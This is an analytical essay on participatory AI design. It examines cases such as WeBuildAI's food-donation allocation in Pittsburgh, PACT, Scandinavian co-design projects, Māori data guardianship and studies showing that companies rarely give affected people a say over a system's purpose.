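Some organisations lost control at the first design decision, the choice of problem. One interviewee's organisation submitted several ideas for a technology company's grant. The company passed over the organisation's clear favourite and chose a language model for analysing policy documents. The grant paid for three months of help from a student team. The students' work led to a publication, but the funding ended and the organisation never used the model.

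Partners also disagreed about what counted as success. An interviewee who worked on Indigenous languages wanted to know how many people in the community used the model, but the university partner's work led to publications instead. Another organisation needed to adapt a company's software for predicting migration, while the company wanted to sell the software it had.

The organisations contributed much more than data. The manager of the environmental complaints project told the students that their accuracy of over 90% looked suspicious. The manager suspected overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones. On a project about bees, staff checked whether a "forest" on the map was really a forest. In India, health workers had to persuade mothers to share their phone numbers, because scammers had used similar programmes. This work could determine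 whether a system functioned at all, but it gave the staff no authority over it.

The two deployed systems were a chatbot that answered farmers' requests for information and a tool that helped government agencies detect misinformation during elections. In both cases, an organisation with a specific need started the project and helped choose the solution. The misinformation team deployed a simple linear regression, a basic statistical model, instead of a tool that only highly trained analysts could run. The organisation behind the chatbot insisted on training for its staff, who kept the system running after the university left.

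Lin and colleagues' interviewees wanted technology teams to "come to us first", and these two cases weakly support that approach. Both were among the seven of 14 projects that organisations had initiated, but the other five of those seven had not reached deployment. If the two successes were distributed at random across the 14 projects, both would be among those seven about 23% of the time.

### Letting a community define the good

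*Envisioning Communities* (Bondi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) argues that the people a system will affect should decide whether it does any good. Its framework, PACT (Participatory Approach to enable Capabilities in communiTies), treats community members as partners throughout a project.

PACT rejects total benefit as the measure of success. Suppose an app saves 900 farmers two hours a week each, and the agency that runs it then closes a telephone line. As a result, another 100 farmers, who have no smartphones, lose five hours a week each. The net gain is 1,300 hours a week, but the farmers who were already worst off are now even worse off.

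Bondi and colleagues instead use the capabilities approach, which the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed. It judges a policy by what people are actually able to do and be, not just by what the law permits. The 100 farmers may use the app, but that permission is of little use without a phone. Under PACT, the farmers would say which abilities matter to them, and the project would count as good only if it took concrete steps to extend those abilities to everyone affected, including the 100.

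PACT answers a question that Floridi and colleagues' definition of AI for social good left open, which is whose preferences count. It also lets the community decide what a system should do and whether to build it. However, members of a community can want different things. Bondi and colleagues give the example of contact-tracing apps during the COVID-19 pandemic, which promised better public health but reduced privacy. They offer guiding questions for handling such differences and describe the list as incomplete. A team that follows PACT will still need a way to combine conflicting answers.

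### How WeBuildAI combined people's preferences

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) tested one way of designing a project with the community it serves, working with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit. Shops and other donors called when they had surplus food. A dispatcher chose a recipient organisation, such as a food pantry or shelter, and a volunteer drove the food there. On a busy day, each dispatcher had to place more than 100 donations. Dispatchers often chose whichever recipient was convenient, and 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations.

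The nonprofit wanted an algorithm that would reduce this workload and distribute food more fairly. Fairer distribution can mean longer journeys for volunteers, because donors are often in wealthier areas and the nearest recipients may not be the people in greatest need.

The researchers recruited three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors (one of the "volunteers" was a couple who took part together). Fifteen of the 23 completed every individual session over the course of a year. The method had six steps:

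1. The researchers chose eight factors that people had often mentioned in earlier interviews and for which reliable data existed. They included travel time, local poverty and income, and the time since a recipient's last donation.
2. Each participant looked at 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and chose which should get a donation. Software used the answers to estimate how much weight the participant gave each factor.
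3. Participants could also write their own rules, giving points for each factor. Thirteen people then answered another 50 to 100 pairs to retrain the first model.
4. The researchers tested both models on 50 new pairs and showed participants where the models disagreed with them. Ten of the 15 people who reached this step chose the model that software had learned, and five chose their own rules.
5. For each incoming donation, every participant's model ranked all the available recipients, and a voting rule combined the rankings.
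6. The dispatcher saw the top 12 recipients, with an explanation of how each group had ranked them, and made the final choice.

Building the models changed some people's views. One volunteer noticed that they had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided that size should not matter. The director of a shelter kept his own rules even though they matched 76% of his answers and the learned model matched 90%. He thought a policy should follow principles, not a series of individual choices. Offering both methods was therefore useful, because the model that best predicts someone's choices may not be one they endorse.

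### A worked example with three pantries

An invented example with two factors shows how the calculation works. The numbers in brackets are the factors' values on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means 60 minutes or a poverty rate of 60%.

| Pantry | Travel time | Local poverty rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 minutes (0.1) | 6% (0.1) |
| B | 18 minutes (0.3) | 30% (0.5) |
| C | 54 minutes (0.9) | 48% (0.8) |

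A learned model multiplies each factor by the weight that a participant gives it and adds up the results. Suppose the staff care most about travel, the recipients care most about poverty, and the volunteers and donors fall in between:

- Staff: poverty − 3 × travel. Pantry A scores −0.2, B scores −0.4 and C scores −1.9, so the order is A, B, C.
- Recipients: 3 × poverty − travel. The scores are 0.2, 1.2 and 1.5, so the order is C, B, A.
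- Volunteers and donors: 3 × poverty − 2 × travel. The scores are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.6, so the order is B, C, A.

WeBuildAI uses the Borda rule to combine such rankings. With *m* options, the option a voter ranks in position *k* gets *m* − *k* points. With three pantries, the first choice gets two points, the second gets one and the third gets none.

The groups had unequal power. All but one participant thought that influence should depend on a group's role, and their suggestions averaged 46% for staff, 24% for recipients, 19% for volunteers and 11% for donors. The example treats each group as a single voter, but in the real system the members of a group split its votes equally, so each of the three staff members had just over 15 votes out of 100.

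| Group | Votes | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | 92 | 46 | 0 |
| Recipients | 24 | 0 | 24 | 48 |
| Volunteers | 19 | 0 | 38 | 19 |
| Donors | 11 | 0 | 22 | 11 |
| Total | 100 | 92 | 130 | 78 |

Pantry B comes first because everyone ranks it first or second. If only first choices counted, A would win with 46 votes, against 30 for B and 24 for C. If each of the four groups had 25 votes, B would still win, but C would overtake A. The voting rule and the division of votes can therefore matter as much as anyone's opinion about poverty or driving. The researchers had chosen the rule before the participants helped decide how to divide the votes.

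The people who eat the donated food had no votes. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients usually don't know where the food comes from and that, for privacy reasons, 412 Food Rescue did not have their contact details. Staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them, so most of the affected community was represented only by proxy. Practitioners, volunteers and donors set the policy in this study, though the researchers hoped to include clients later.

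### What the allocation did differently

The researchers ran the algorithm on 1,760 donations from 2018 and compared its choices with those the dispatchers had made. *WeBuildAI* reports that the algorithm did better on both fairness and distance. The Gini index in the table measures inequality, from 0 if every organisation gets the same number of donations to 100 if one organisation gets them all.

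| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per recipient organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of recipients with the fewest | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Choosing recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32, so spreading donations more evenly doesn't require a vote. More impressively, the algorithm also sent more food to poorer areas without making journeys longer.

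This was a simulation, though. It accounted for opening hours and the types of food each organisation accepted, but not for every problem a dispatcher faces, such as a pantry whose fridge is already full. The researchers also did not compare the algorithm with one designed by experts alone. A programmer who gave sensible weights to distance, poverty and past donations might have done just as well.

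Much of the benefit in Pittsburgh may have come from replacing hurried choices with a deliberate formula, regardless of who set the weights. Stanford University's *Researchers tap data science to aid volunteering nonprofits* (2026) makes this more plausible. It reports that researchers worked with Feeding America, a network of food banks, to redesign its matching algorithm, and that the new version sent more donations to smaller food banks and reduced waste.

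WeBuildAI nevertheless passes the test of decision influence at the design stage, because participants' answers directly set the formula's weights. The process also corrected some staff assumptions. Employees discovered that they disagreed about whether to favour mid-sized or large organisations. One had believed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but realised that she had mainly been hearing from people who complained.

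In *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, Robertson and Salehi (2020) criticise this general approach. Using school assignment as their example, they argue that ranking a fixed set of options gives people an insufficient and unequal voice. A parent can rank five schools but can't use the ranking to ask for a better one nearby. In Pittsburgh, a participant could give poverty more weight but couldn't use the model to propose, say, evening deliveries. The earlier interviews partly answer this objection because people could suggest factors, but the researchers kept only those with reliable data.

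Participants can also help define the options. In *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), a method for sharing out a public budget, a committee of citizens defines the kinds of impact that matter before anyone ranks or scores a project. Those categories become parameters in the algorithm and affect which projects it can fund.

### Whether anyone used it

When Lee and colleagues published their results, they had connected the tool to 412 Food Rescue's software but had not yet tested it in daily work. A simpler, related tool called Suggested Nonprofits later went into use on Food Rescue Hero, a software platform used by 412 Food Rescue and similar organisations. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing data for fairer food distribution* describes how the tool grew out of research with Min Kyung Lee, the lead researcher on WeBuildAI, and Jonathan Lynn. Food Rescue Hero listed the tool among its updates for 2024.

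The Suggested Nonprofits tool first removes recipients that are closed or can't accept the food. It then ranks organisations higher if they are close to the donor or have not had a donation recently. Dispatchers still make the final choice. The lead dispatch coordinator at 412 Food Rescue said the tool had helped staff send food to newer or underserved nonprofits.

The platform's account does not mention the participants' voting models, and the tool leaves out local need. Food Rescue Hero explains that some of its partners' areas lack data on food insecurity, so using that data would help some partners more than others. That is a reasonable concern for a platform that served almost 3,000 nonprofits in 2023. But the 2019 models also used poverty and income, and the account doesn't explain why the tool could not use these instead.

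Staff in the original study gave the most weight to distance and time since the last donation, the two factors that raise an organisation's rank. Donors, recipients and volunteers tended to spread their weight more evenly, including on poverty and access to food. One volunteer worried that the staff gave too little weight to need. She still trusted the collective algorithm because her model had a vote in it, but nothing in the published description of the later tool suggests that her model has a vote there. The research probably influenced a real product, but the product seems to have lost the part that gave people other than staff a say.

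### Design changes in Scandinavia

In the 1970s, Scandinavian trade unions and researchers developed participatory design so that workers could influence the machines and computers introduced in their workplaces. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) applies this tradition to AI and describes five cases. To illustrate their ideas, the researchers chose cases that at least one of them knew well, so the cases show what participation can change but not how often it does.

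The clearest change was at a start-up that used machine learning to make very local weather forecasts for farmers and discussed prototypes with them in workshops. Its maps looked blurry because they showed probabilities. Farmers were used to crisp radar images and might have concluded that the new maps were worse, although the forecasts were more accurate. The company chose a design that was closer to what farmers expected but still faithful to the model's output.

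Whether this was an improvement depends on how farmers read the new map. If the old one confused them, they may now make better use of the forecast. But a sharper map can make an uncertain forecast look certain, and a farmer might then leave a crop in the field a day too long. A test of farmers' decisions with each map could show which one serves them better.

At LEGO, workers who check the quality of bricks rejected augmented-reality glasses that would have shown them where to measure. They preferred an ordinary computer display, and the team eventually built a screen into the table. In the workshops, the team also learned that many errors involved nearly symmetrical pieces, so the researchers concentrated on recognising which way round these pieces lay and generated extra training images of them. The workers influenced the system's goal and, indirectly, its data, but the researchers alone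 chose the AI methods. The project produced prototypes, and nobody studied their long-term use.

Many Wikipedia articles are "orphans": no other article links to them, so readers rarely find them. A browser extension called Wikinsert colours the sentences in which an editor might add a link, and leaves the editing to people. According to Elmqvist and colleagues, discussions between editors and researchers led to this design instead of a more automated one.

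The editors' preference is believable, but it is hard to know how much difference the discussions made. The Wikimedia Foundation already had a "humans-first" AI strategy that favored the same choice. The user study involved only five editors, all of whom had helped develop AI for Wikipedia. Other editors, especially those with a long backlog of orphan articles, might have welcomed more automation.

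Students in one school project had more direct influence on a model's behaviour than most other participants in these cases. They discussed the emotional tone of sentences from Hans Christian Andersen's fairy tales and labelled them, and the labels became training data for a language model. If a class labels a sentence sad instead of neutral, it changes what the model learns.

### Crisis tools with the Red Cross

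Nesta, a British research and innovation foundation, tried participatory methods in humanitarian work. For a year from April 2021, it worked with the Red Cross in Nepal and Cameroon and with the international Red Cross federation. The UK Humanitarian Innovation Hub funded the work with a grant.

The team in Nepal developed NFRI-Predict, which predicts the non-food relief items (NFRI), such as blankets, that different kinds of household will need after a disaster. The team in Cameroon developed Report and Respond, a French-language text-message service that lets volunteers report a rumour about COVID-19, check whether it is accurate and get advice on how to respond.

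Nesta argues that teams working thousands of miles away are likely to miss which problems matter and which data could help. This is a good reason to involve local people, and the project gave the national Red Cross societies a larger role than local organisations have in many AI partnerships. These frontline organisations helped to make the tools and co-wrote IFRC Solferino Academy's *Collective Crisis Intelligence* (2022), which discusses the lessons of the pilots.

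Both tools were proofs of concept, so they are better evidence that such a partnership is feasible than that it improves aid. Their features also don't prove that participants influenced decisions. Text messages suit a volunteer in the field, for example, but an experienced developer might have chosen them without asking anyone. To show that participation mattered, the team would need a record of the earlier plan and of who objected to it. Such a record might show, for instance, that a household in Nepal said it needed a tarpaulin more than the blankets in the standard package, and that the team then added a category to the model.

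### When a community says no

Nobody in these projects had to accept the advice they received. The start-up could have kept its blurry map, for example, and LEGO could have bought the glasses. Developers sometimes have good reasons to overrule people, as B's team did when it refused to collect photographs of workers. But if developers can always overrule a community, its influence depends on their goodwill.

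People outside a project can sometimes stop it. In Boston, policymakers and developers planned to use software to set school start times in a way that would reduce racial disparities. Lee and colleagues report that the design did not consider important values and constraints of the people affected. The community objected, and the city never adopted the schedule. The community changed the most basic design decision, whether to use a system at all, but did so through protest after the developers had done the work. Refusing a system can also have drawbacks, since the racial disparities in the existing schedule were a real problem.

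An organisation that has something developers need can refuse much earlier. One of Lin and colleagues' interviewees, who managed data science for an international organisation working with refugees, turned away companies that wanted to try out their products. The manager said that refugees were "not guinea pigs" and that companies should wait until the organisation contacted them. This protects refugees from careless experiments, but the organisation still makes the decision, not the refugees.

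After their workshops in Montréal, Mushkani and colleagues proposed a process for developing AI that includes community veto rights and shared checkpoints. With a veto, the charity's households could block a threshold instead of only criticising it. The proposal has not been tested on a real project, and it would need rules about who can use the veto, because the charity might never help anyone if any one household could block any threshold.

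### Who controls the language data

In some language projects, the community holds the data, the skills or both, which gives it more than a veto. Companies have less reason to build tools for languages with few speakers or little text online. *Power to the People?* (2022) argues that participatory approaches can be critical in collecting data that represents people whom datasets usually leave out.

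Masakhane, a research network for African languages, recruited people to build translation systems for languages they spoke. The resulting work covered more than 30 languages, produced new datasets and benchmarks, and allowed people with no formal training to contribute to the science. Elmqvist and colleagues cite it as evidence that participation can grow beyond small local projects.

Speakers in such a project are both practitioners and members of the affected community. They can find the texts, train the model and judge whether a translation sounds right, so they make many of the design decisions themselves without having to persuade a separate developer, starting with the decision to build a system for their language at all. However, people without a computer, spare time or a reliable internet connection will find it much harder to join, so the participants are only part of the community.

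Masakhane has shared much of its work openly, which helps other researchers build on it but also makes it hard to deny anyone access. Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster whose chief technology officer helped write Partnership on AI's guide, has been more restrictive. In 2018, it asked Māori speakers to record themselves reading phrases, collected about 300 hours of speech in ten days, and used the recordings to build speech recognition. It protects such data with a licence named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori principle of guardianship, and regards itself as the data's guardian rather than its owner. Others must ask permission to use the data, and their use must benefit Māori people.

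*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) treats data stewardship and licensing as a form of participation separate from co-design. Its signs include licence terms, consent rules and committees that decide who gets access. Stewardship gives a community powers that an advisory role does not. If a company wanted those 300 hours of speech for a product that would monitor call-centre workers, an advisory panel could object, but the company could ignore it. A guardian could withhold the recordings or bargain over their use, for instance by allowing a tool for schools but not one for surveillance, or by asking for a share of the income.

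The farmers in the Scandinavian case have much less control. They decide where to put the weather stations, but the start-up owns both the stations and the data. Elmqvist and colleagues consider this necessary because farmers fear that public data about their fields could affect prices and competition. In return, the farmers get better forecasts. They can presumably refuse to host a station, but ownership gives the company much more say over what happens to the data.

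### Where data licences fail

A licence gives a community leverage only if developers can't easily get similar data elsewhere. Te Hiku Media can refuse a request for its archive, but it can't stop a company from collecting other Māori speech on the internet. OpenAI's paper on Whisper, a speech recognition model released in 2022, lists more than 1,000 hours of audio labelled as Māori in the training data. OpenAI did not need Te Hiku Media's permission to build a model that handles the language.

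Breaches are also hard to prove and to undo. Elmqvist and colleagues point out that once a model has absorbed data into its weights (the numbers that determine its output), ownership and control become difficult to resolve. A guardian may suspect that a company used its recordings but be unable to prove it. Even with proof, it would have to pay lawyers, possibly in another country, and deleting the recordings from the company's files would not remove their effect on the trained model. Prevention is therefore much more valuable than enforcement, so a guardian has a strong reason to check an applicant's plans before sharing anything.

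A licence also doesn't settle who speaks for a community. Some people who recorded phrases may want their language on every phone, even if a foreign company profits, while others may want no company to have it. The guardian has to choose between them. This is still likely to be better than letting the company choose, because speakers can more easily question a local broadcaster, but they need a way to do so.

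Dependence on funding can weaken a community's control even if its licence is sound. The interviewee who worked on Indigenous languages told Lin and colleagues that it was important for the community organisation to lead. But when it applied for a grant with a university, the interviewee considered putting the university in charge because universities had usually won such grants. In later rounds, the organisation had to work with another partner because of the funder's views on efficiency. That partner misunderstood the local context, and the collaboration failed. An organisation in that position may have to share data with someone it would rather refuse, even if it owns all the data.

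Funders could reduce this pressure by paying the community organisation directly and covering legal advice and the review of requests to use its data. Community members who attend meetings about those requests have costs too. One participant in the Montréal workshops said monthly meetings could continue only if the budget covered childcare and travel.

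## How often participation reaches a decision

Nobody has a good figure for how often participatory meetings change a system, though a funder asked to cover childcare and travel might reasonably want one. The projects people write about, such as the food rescue algorithm in Pittsburgh, are mostly ones where participation had some effect. A team whose workshops changed nothing has less to publish, and a community group that gave up after two meetings rarely publishes anything.

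Selective publication can make participation look more effective than it is. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 AI projects consult the people they affect, and 100 of them change a design decision as a result. If teams publish 60% of the projects with a change and 10% of the rest, readers will find 60 projects with a change and 90 without. They will conclude that participation changes a decision 40% of the time, when the true figure is 10%.

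To correct for this, we divide the odds of success among published projects by the ratio of the publication rate for successes to the rate for failures. Here the published odds are 2 to 3 and the ratio is six, so the true odds are 1 to 9, a 10% success rate. For real projects, the ratio is unknown. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) proposed a searchable database of design failures, especially failures of participation, which would help researchers estimate the ratio.

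### An atlas of 131 projects

The broadest collection so far is an online atlas that Mushkani built from public documents available by early 2026. It contains 131 participatory AI projects, some from an earlier review and others from new searches. The table shows the stages at which people outside the development team had input, and one project can count at several stages.

| Stage | Projects | Share of 131 |
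|---|---|---|
| Problem formulation | 85 | 65% |
| Governance | 72 | 55% |
| Evaluation | 57 | 44% |
| Data collection | 37 | 28% |
| Deployment | 33 | 25% |
| Design | 24 | 18% |
| Model training | 16 | 12% |
| Model development | 9 | 7% |

The 65% in the first row looks encouraging because problem formulation is when a team settles what a system is for, but it covers only projects that already had a route to influence. Mushkani included a project in the atlas only if documents described a way for affected people, their representatives or frontline staff to influence decisions, and left out projects that only tested a product on users. The figure therefore doesn't measure how common projects with such a route are. Mushkani also searched mainly in English and German, and half the projects are in North America or Europe.

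A route to influence may also go unused. Mushkani looked for signs that input had changed decisions, and the atlas's records include notes on the evidence for participation. However, Mushkani lists no separate field for outcomes, and the paper gives no count of projects in which a decision changed. Only 29 records include an end year, so it is often hard to tell whether a project has finished, let alone how it turned out.

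The low figures for model training and development are harder to interpret. Developers may be keeping the technical work to themselves, or a community that has chosen a system's goal may not care which type of model is used. Documents written for the public may also leave out technical choices that participants influenced.

### Eighty papers that called themselves participatory

The results are much less encouraging in a less selective collection of papers. For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) searched computing conferences for papers that described designing an AI system with participatory methods. They kept 80, without requiring evidence that participants could influence anything important, and coded how much say people had.

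All 80 projects let people shape the user interface, for example how a system explains its output. Only eight involved them in shaping the system's scope and purpose. Eight allowed input on the model itself, including its features, objective or decision thresholds. In the charity's case, most of these teams would have asked households about the wording of a letter but not about the cut-off score.

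None of the 80 projects let participants rule out AI. This is partly a result of how the researchers found the papers, since a team whose participants persuaded it to use a paper form instead of AI would be unlikely to publish on designing an AI system. The research literature can therefore leave out the cases where participation had its strongest effect, as well as those where it failed.

Because of this, correcting for publication bias could raise or lower the share. Eight out of 80 is odds of 1 to 9. If teams that shared control over a system's purpose were twice as likely to publish, the true share would be about 5%. If they were half as likely, perhaps because community partners had little use for a conference paper, it would be about 18%. These figures are illustrative, but under either assumption fewer than one project in five would give people a say over its purpose. Even fewer would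 change their purpose as a result, because having a say doesn't guarantee a change.

In 68 of the 80 projects, teams collected people's preferences or values through methods such as surveys, interviews and role-play, and 57 of those 68 engaged people only once. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects. Only three projects involved community members from beginning to end.

Delgado and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who had written some of these papers. Many had wanted to share more power but lacked the time or money. Academics had to fit the work into semesters and publish quickly, while staff at companies had to justify it in terms of their managers' targets. One interviewee said that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", but thought this was better than nothing.

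Some teams saved time by having teachers stand in for children, actors for patients, and technology employees for the demographic groups they belonged to. Other teams trained models on people's preferences and counted the models' predictions as votes, as in Pittsburgh. One interviewee who had worked on such a system found that many participants had very different priorities by the end of the process. Votes predicted from their first answers would no longer have matched their views.

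### What companies do with outside input

Published guidance sets much higher expectations than this. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including governments, international bodies and civil society groups but no companies. In these documents, they found five expected benefits of involving people in AI development. They then surveyed 130 AI practitioners, mostly recruited through a paid research panel, and interviewed ten of them.

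| Promised benefit | Organisations (of 29) | What the study found in companies |
|---|---|---|
| Rebalancing decision power | 26 | 11% involved people in order to give agency to those affected |
| Understanding the social setting | 26 | 58% wanted to understand people's needs, but mostly those of users and customers |
| Anticipating risks | 22 | Attention went mainly to legal, financial and reputational risks |
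| Public understanding and trust | 16 | 14% involved people in order to increase public trust |
| Public scrutiny and monitoring | 15 | Outside checks mostly served legal compliance |

Companies mainly involved people who could help them sell a product. Typical end users took part in 58% of cases. Although 32% of practitioners said their system affected people who did not use it, only 11% had involved such people. Similarly, 28% said their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved the public. Whether practitioners expected a system to affect a group made no statistically significant difference to whether that group took part.

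Companies also tended to seek input late. The most common methods were testing prototypes (42%) and testing usability (41%), by which point the goal and main features are usually fixed. None of the ten interviewees had set a system's goal together with its users or other affected people. Nearly all said their own managers or a client's managers had set the goal, and only three had used outside input to check whether it was worth pursuing.

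The interviews suggest why. Eight of the ten interviewees said that what people told them could conflict with their company's commercial interests, and seven said the same about what managers or colleagues already believed. One described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". This interviewee had found serious risks to a vulnerable group, but the managers cared only about the possible bad press.

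These practitioners had answered an advertisement about involving stakeholders, so they were probably more interested in it than most, and typical commercial practice may be worse. The study covered companies and not charities, but a charity that buys a finished product is also affected by whether and how the supplier consulted stakeholders.

An earlier study, *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023), found similar obstacles at AI companies. It drew on interviews with nine people at commercial AI labs and three outside experts, held between September 2022 and January 2023. The study concluded that participation in these companies was piecemeal, gave the public no decision-making power and had little lasting effect. It cost a lot, and often nobody was clearly responsible for it. One interviewee recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants.

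The labs also had little reason to publish what they did. Some interviewees worried about their company's reputation, and one thought that details of its methods could count as intellectual property. Companies may therefore have made changes that outsiders don't know about. But Groves and colleagues mostly recruited people interested in participation, and even these interviewees struggled to describe examples from their own workplaces, so a large number of hidden successes is unlikely, at least in the labs studied.

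*The Equitable AI Research Roundtable (EARR)* (Smith-Loud, Smart et al., 2023) describes a group of outside experts that has advised Google's teams since 2019. The members come from nonprofits and universities, work on subjects such as education, law and economic justice, and are paid for their time. This long relationship avoids the problem of the single two-hour workshop. But the roundtable cannot veto products and has no formal role in Google's AI governance, although the governance process refers some teams to it.

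In one session, a product team wanted to check its methods for estimating people's demographic characteristics, which it needed to test whether a product worked equally well for different groups. The experts replied that the deeper problem was whether people trusted a large technology company with such data, an objection that a technical team might miss. However, Smith-Loud and colleagues, who include both Google staff and roundtable members, do not report whether the team changed its plan. They describe other effects only in general terms, such as more varied datasets or a move away from harmful uses.

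### When consultation becomes participation-washing

Much of this practice could be criticized as participation-washing. Sloane and colleagues warned that the word "participation" can cover very different relationships. People who label images or solve a website's picture puzzles help build AI, often without pay or without knowing it. Others attend a short consultation. A few have a long partnership with developers that benefits both sides and gives participants real influence. A company that involves people only in the first or second way can still gain the reputation that comes with the third.

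An interviewee at a large company bluntly described to Groves and colleagues how participation sounds from the inside: "we talked to some Black people. And they said it's fine."

Making participation compulsory could make the problem worse. Young, Ehsan and colleagues note in *Participation versus scale* (2024) that regulators have joined academics and campaigners in calling for affected communities to have a central role in AI. Sloane and colleagues write that city planning workshops can become a performance once officials require them for a permit. A law that required proof of a meeting would probably lead to many meetings, but they might not influence decisions.

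Not all weak participation deserves the charge. In Arnstein's Denver case, residents had no guaranteed power but still changed the programme. The charge also applies less to Google's roundtable because its organisers say plainly that it has no veto, even if they present it as a step towards "community-based decision making". The charge depends on whether any answer from the participants could have changed the decision, and whether the organisers were honest about this.

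Practitioners have defended imperfect projects too. Prabhakar, Arora and Arora (2023), in *Participation in AI*, argue that people can trust a participatory process even if they don't fully understand the system or take part equally, provided there is a commitment to making participation possible. This is a sensible reply to anyone who expects every farmer to understand machine learning, but it is weaker when the company has already made the decision. Delgado and colleagues point out that some participation can then be worse than none, because it takes people's time and may replace something more meaningful.

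### Local participation and general-purpose models

Scale makes participation difficult even for an honest company. Many AI products now rely on foundation models, large general-purpose models that developers adapt for many tasks. The same model might help a clinic take notes, a bank answer complaints and an aid agency translate messages. Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024) argue in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* that this range of uses creates a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how far affected communities can shape such a model directly.

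They give two reasons. First, a few companies control most of these models and have little incentive to share decisions with outsiders. Second, participation works best when people can draw on what they know about a particular place, but a foundation model is supposed to work everywhere. A teacher can judge the risks of a tutoring tool in her own classroom, but her experience is much less useful if a company asks her whether a model should prioritize being respectful or conveying clear intentions.

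Participation is also expensive to repeat. Suppose a company holds ten workshops while designing a tool for one hospital, then sells the tool to 500. Copying the software costs almost nothing, but giving every hospital the same attention would take 5,000 workshops. Sloane and colleagues argue that companies usually expect a product to spread without such costs, so the early participation matters less and less as the product reaches new places.

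Public participation can influence a foundation model, as it did when the public's principle on disability rights reached Claude. But the voters had no say over the model's training data or uses, so the case is still fairly consistent with the argument that participation in foundation models is limited.

Some critics reply that participation doesn't have to match the scale of the model. Moats and Ganguly (2024), in *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale*, reviewed an OpenAI programme that funded ten teams to design ways for the public to influence AI. They found that the programme assumed, among other things, that participation must scale, concerns a single model and should produce abstract principles on which people agree. They encourage other forms of participation, perhaps run by someone other than technology companies. Young, in *Participatory AI Begin with the Most Affected People*,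 also accepts that community input and centralised technology are in deep tension, but thinks developers can resolve this by working on problems that communities have identified.

Suresh and colleagues offer the most detailed alternative, which adds two levels above the foundation model. At the domain level, organisations in a field such as health care share data, tests and rules. At the application level, the people a particular tool will affect help decide what it does and whether to use it.

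Their example is software that listens to medical appointments and writes the notes. It must cope with many accents and dialects, and a single clinic is unlikely to have enough recordings to check that it does. Patient organisations could therefore pool recordings from their communities, use them to adapt a shared speech model, and agree on which risks to test for. Each clinic's patients and staff could then decide whether they wanted the software at all. Because they would not have to repeat the shared work, 500 clinics could each hold one or two meetings instead of ten.

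The same arrangement could suit AI for social good, because people would be answering questions they know something about. A network of aid agencies could test how well a model translates what refugees say about their health, while people in one camp decide whether a translation tool should be used at appointments.

This proposal is plausible but untested. Suresh and colleagues' cases are hypothetical, though based on real uses of AI and discussions with experts. An adapted model also inherits faults from the foundation model, which the patient organisations can't retrain. And a domain group has to decide whom to invite. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, point out that as systems grow, more people have only an indirect connection to them, such as writers whose jobs AI may threaten.

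Such people may have more influence through bargaining than through workshops. Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI. Suresh and colleagues suggest that a journalists' union could license its members' work collectively. This might give the union some power over the data in the foundation model itself, whereas a reporter who objected alone to the use of her articles would have almost none.

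### A record that someone can check

Better records would let researchers count how often each of these approaches works. Mushkani proposes that every project record at least the stage at which people had input, the groups that took part, the decisions they influenced and how their input reached those decisions. To check for influence, a reader also needs to know what the team had planned before it received that input. In the study of resubmitted conference papers, researchers could identify real changes only because they had both versions.

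The table applies this to the charity with two possible thresholds, assuming the charity had planned to use the stricter one but changed its mind after a meeting.

| Question | Entry that nobody can check | Entry that somebody can check |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part? | Stakeholders | 12 households from the area and three caseworkers |
| At which stage? | Throughout the project | After testing the model, before launch |
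| Which decision? | The design | How many of 1,000 households to flag |
| How did input reach it? | We listened to feedback | The manager agreed in advance to follow a majority vote |
| What changed? | The system became fairer | The number flagged rose from 200 to 400, so the model missed 20 households in need instead of 60, and each grant fell from $200 to $100 |

The last entry includes the cost of the change, so readers can disagree about whether it was an improvement. They can also look for the minutes of the meeting and compare the two versions of the plan. Readers don't need the households' names to do any of this, and the charity could withhold further details if publishing them would put anyone at risk.

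Participants should be able to add their own account, since the manager may describe the meeting more favorably than they would. Mushkani's atlas keeps outside comments separate from edits to a record, so a project's owner can't remove criticism by rewriting the entry. A caseworker could comment, for example, that the charity had ordered 400 letters before anyone voted.

The charity should keep the same record if the households ask for the looser threshold and the manager refuses. The last row would read "nothing", followed by the manager's reasons. If charities file only meetings that changed something, the next atlas will have the same bias as the published cases.
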